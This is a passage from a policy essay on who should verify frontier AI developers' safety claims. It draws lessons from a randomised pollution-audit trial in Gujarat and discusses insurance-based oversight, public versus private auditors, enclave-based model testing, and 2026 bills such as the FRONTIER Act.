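A randomised trial in India shows how much it matters who hires the auditor. Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

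The old system already had safeguards of the kind that Ball and others propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. Yet factories in the trial's control group paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

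The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
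- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
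| Readings for airborne particles that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings for airborne particles that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones improved.

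Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. A regulator could not have usefully judged whether a particular auditor was trustworthy, because the auditor's honesty depended on who paid it and who checked its work.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, since every factory in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if factories can still choose their auditors, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even when someone repeats a few of the readings. The researchers also have some non-experimental evidence that tying pay to accuracy helped in the second year.

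The regulator also had to act on the reports, or more honest auditing would have given factories little reason to change. In the year before the trial, it had disconnected the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories. It kept its harshest penalties for those far above the limit, which probably explains why the dirtiest ones improved most.

The lesson from pollution applies only partly to frontier AI. Two engineers with the same instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney. Similarly, an evaluator could repeat a developer's test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, or check the records to see whether the developer ran the tests it promised. But a claim that catastrophic risk is low can't be checked by repeating a measurement. If a regulator paid verifiers according to how closely they agreed with a second opinion on such claims, the verifiers would learn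 to guess what the second expert would say.

Random assignment is also harder with few verifiers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and each visit to measure a factory's emissions takes about a day. Learning how a frontier developer works takes much longer, and frequent reassignment would waste that knowledge. Assigning a verifier to a developer for two or three years might be a reasonable compromise, as long as the developer couldn't dismiss the verifier.

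### Making the verifier pay for its mistakes

Weil would give the job to insurers. The government would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, and the insurers would assess the developers' safety themselves or hire specialists to do it. An insurer whose assessment was too lenient would lose money when victims claimed compensation. Developers would remain legally liable, without the protection Ball proposes.

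Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical products, is a precedent for independent verification. It began in 1894 with backing from insurers that lost money when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt, so they want honest testing. Many potential victims of an AI disaster wouldn't be customers, so AI verifiers need some other reason to test honestly.

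Weil argues that the government wouldn't have to judge AI models itself. It would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, as it does in other kinds of insurance. Developers would pay more for coverage if their models were hard to assess, which would reward them for being open.

Weil accepts that insurance has a weakness, because insurers can also go bankrupt. Suppose an insurer has $20 billion. One developer has a 1 percent chance a year of causing $2 billion of harm, so the insurer expects to pay $20 million. Another has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the insurer can't lose more than its $20 billion, so it again expects to pay $20 million. Both developers would pay about the same premium, although the second's expected harm is 50 times greater. Insurance therefore brings developers' goals closer to the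 public's for accidents of moderate size but does little about the largest ones. Weil would keep public oversight for those and make insurers disclose their risk assessments. Many precautions, such as better containment during tests, would reduce the risk of both moderate and very large accidents.

Insurers also need honest information. LawAI, a research institute, says early cyber insurers struggled because most companies kept attacks secret to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Most insurers started by covering data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's system for collecting pilots' reports. So the insurance plan shares a difficulty with trusting developers, because both depend on developers disclosing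 their failures.

Weil suggests making all frontier developers pay a share when one of them causes a catastrophe, as American law does with nuclear reactor operators. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) explains that developers would then have a reason to monitor each other and share safety technology. Suppose five developers are worth $1 trillion each and one causes a $10 trillion disaster. That developer could pay victims at most $1 trillion alone, but all five together could pay up to $5 trillion. The careless developer still can't lose more than it owns, so its own incentives barely change, but its competitors now have up to $4 trillion at stake in how careful it is.

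This would use the law to create the shared interest that led nuclear utilities to inspect each other after Three Mile Island. Those utilities let staff from other companies into their plants, but AI developers guard their methods closely, so they would probably need a verifier they all trusted to carry out the inspections.

### Which checks the government should do itself

Some checks may be too important to leave to any private verifier. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States, that cover products such as aircraft, radio equipment, medical software and company accounts. It divides an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and proposes three steps for deciding who should do each part.

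The choice of auditor should depend first on how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risk is uncertain, the information is sensitive, or the company's claims are expensive to verify. In the nine systems, public bodies did more of the work when audits were more critical. The choice should then depend, especially for less critical audits, on who has the staff, expertise and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them.

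Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI models, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check a company's management and security, and run tests that only require sending questions to a model. A large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for its share of the work.

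The rule is sensible, but the comparison gives it only modest support. Stein and colleagues say they describe how existing systems divide the work and didn't measure how well those systems perform. They assume that a system works better when its auditors suit the type of risk. Aviation shows why it is risky to treat this pattern as a recommendation. They class it as a case where public bodies are heavily involved in all three parts of the audit. On the 737 MAX, the FAA was formally involved in all three, but Boeing's employees made most of the findings.

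Readers need to know how thorough an audit was, whoever did it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. At the lowest level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Such labels would stop a company from presenting a quick review as a full inspection. But a higher level would be convincing only if somebody had shown that its methods caught problems the lower levels missed.

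Deeper audits also require developers to open up systems they want to keep secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one solution, tried with Google by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of Google's computer system. Both sides approved the code before the encrypted test questions and model weights went in. Google couldn't see the questions beforehand, so it couldn't train the model to answer them, and AVERI didn't need a copy of the model.

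The method suits question-and-answer tests. It can't show whether managers pressure a safety team or whether agents inside the company run without monitoring, so a verifier would still need to visit the company and talk to its staff.

Private verifiers are also still small. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors included current and former employees of frontier AI companies, but no executives. Fourteen people could run useful pilots but couldn't audit every frontier developer in depth twice a year.

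### The first laws and bills

American lawmakers have started to adopt the idea anyway. According to Weil, Connecticut has gone furthest. In spring 2026 it passed a law creating a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification will help a company defend itself in court but will not fully protect it from liability. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model.

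California's SB 813 would have offered developers protection from tort claims if they met the standards of a private organisation approved by the state's attorney general. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, supported the bill, which failed in the 2026 session. Weil expects similar proposals in the future.

The most ambitious plan is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July 2026. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains how it would treat companies of different sizes:

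| Developer | Size over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on development | A licensed IVO judges every six months whether its safety framework is adequate |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on development | An auditor certifies that it follows its own framework |
| Other frontier developers | No minimum | None, but they must publish reports on new models and report serious incidents |

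The IVO would have access to the company's full operations and records. It would send its report to the company and a new under secretary in the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company couldn't quietly negotiate a better result before the government saw the report. The Commerce Department would license the IVOs and could revoke their licences for biased or careless work. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development or release.

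But each very large developer would choose its own IVO. King argues that developers will avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but a developer could also mistake thoroughness for slowness, or prefer a verifier that is quick because it asks few questions, and lax auditors in Gujarat had plenty of customers.

The bill also differs from ARI's plan, under which only the government would decide whether a framework was good enough. The FRONTIER Act would leave that decision mostly to an IVO, though the government would set the licensing criteria. Deciding how much catastrophic risk is acceptable is the kind of choice Hadfield and Clark say belongs to elected governments. The bill would therefore be closer to their plan if the Commerce Department also set the outcome that IVOs had to verify.

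King supports the bill but points out two gaps. A company that spends $20 billion on development but earns no revenue wouldn't count as very large. And the government could raise the amount of computing power that defines a frontier model but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less. The bill would override new state laws on auditing, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The bill had gone to two House committees when King wrote.

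### What verifiers need from the state

A good verifier can provide a check that doesn't depend on the developer's managers. It can also hire experts whom a government agency couldn't afford or recruit quickly enough. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a post on Ball's blog Hyperdimensional, points out that without such checks, no one verifies that developers follow the safety plans they publish. It compares this to making companies publish their accounts without having them audited.

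A verifier can't make the developer want what the public wants, and has no authority to decide what the public should want. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which separate bodies build the AI, test it and set the standard, and companies choose whether to take part. But Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* accepts that only a government can set minimum requirements that apply to everyone. Such requirements matter because the developers that most need a verifier are the least likely to volunteer for one.

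The state also has to give verifiers a legal right to see what they need, which METR and Britain's AISI lack. A verifier that depends on a developer's goodwill for access has a reason to soften its criticism. Even with that right, a verifier needs the company's employees to tell it where to look, so those who speak to it need protection.

The trial in Gujarat suggests that the government could collect a fee from frontier developers, pay verifiers from a common fund and assign them itself. It would also have to check the verifiers' work. If the FRONTIER Act covered five very large developers, their IVOs would produce ten reports a year. Rechecking a fifth of them, as in Gujarat, would cover only two, so most verifiers would go unchecked in any given year.

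With so few reports, it would be better to recheck part of each one. Suppose a report rests on ten main claims, three of which lack good evidence. If government experts pick two claims at random and examine them closely, they have a 53 percent chance of picking at least one of the poorly supported ones. With two such reports a year, the chance over the year rises to 78 percent. This works only if the experts can recognise a poorly supported claim, so the government still needs some experts as skilled as the verifier's, though far fewer.

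Finally, a bad report needs legal consequences, because otherwise a developer that a verifier refuses to certify can release its model anyway. Under Ball's plan, the developer would lose its protection from some lawsuits. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could stop the model, but only if the danger was catastrophic and imminent. If a report finds a framework inadequate but no immediate danger, the government needs penalties in between, such as a fine or a delay to the next release until the developer fixes the problem.
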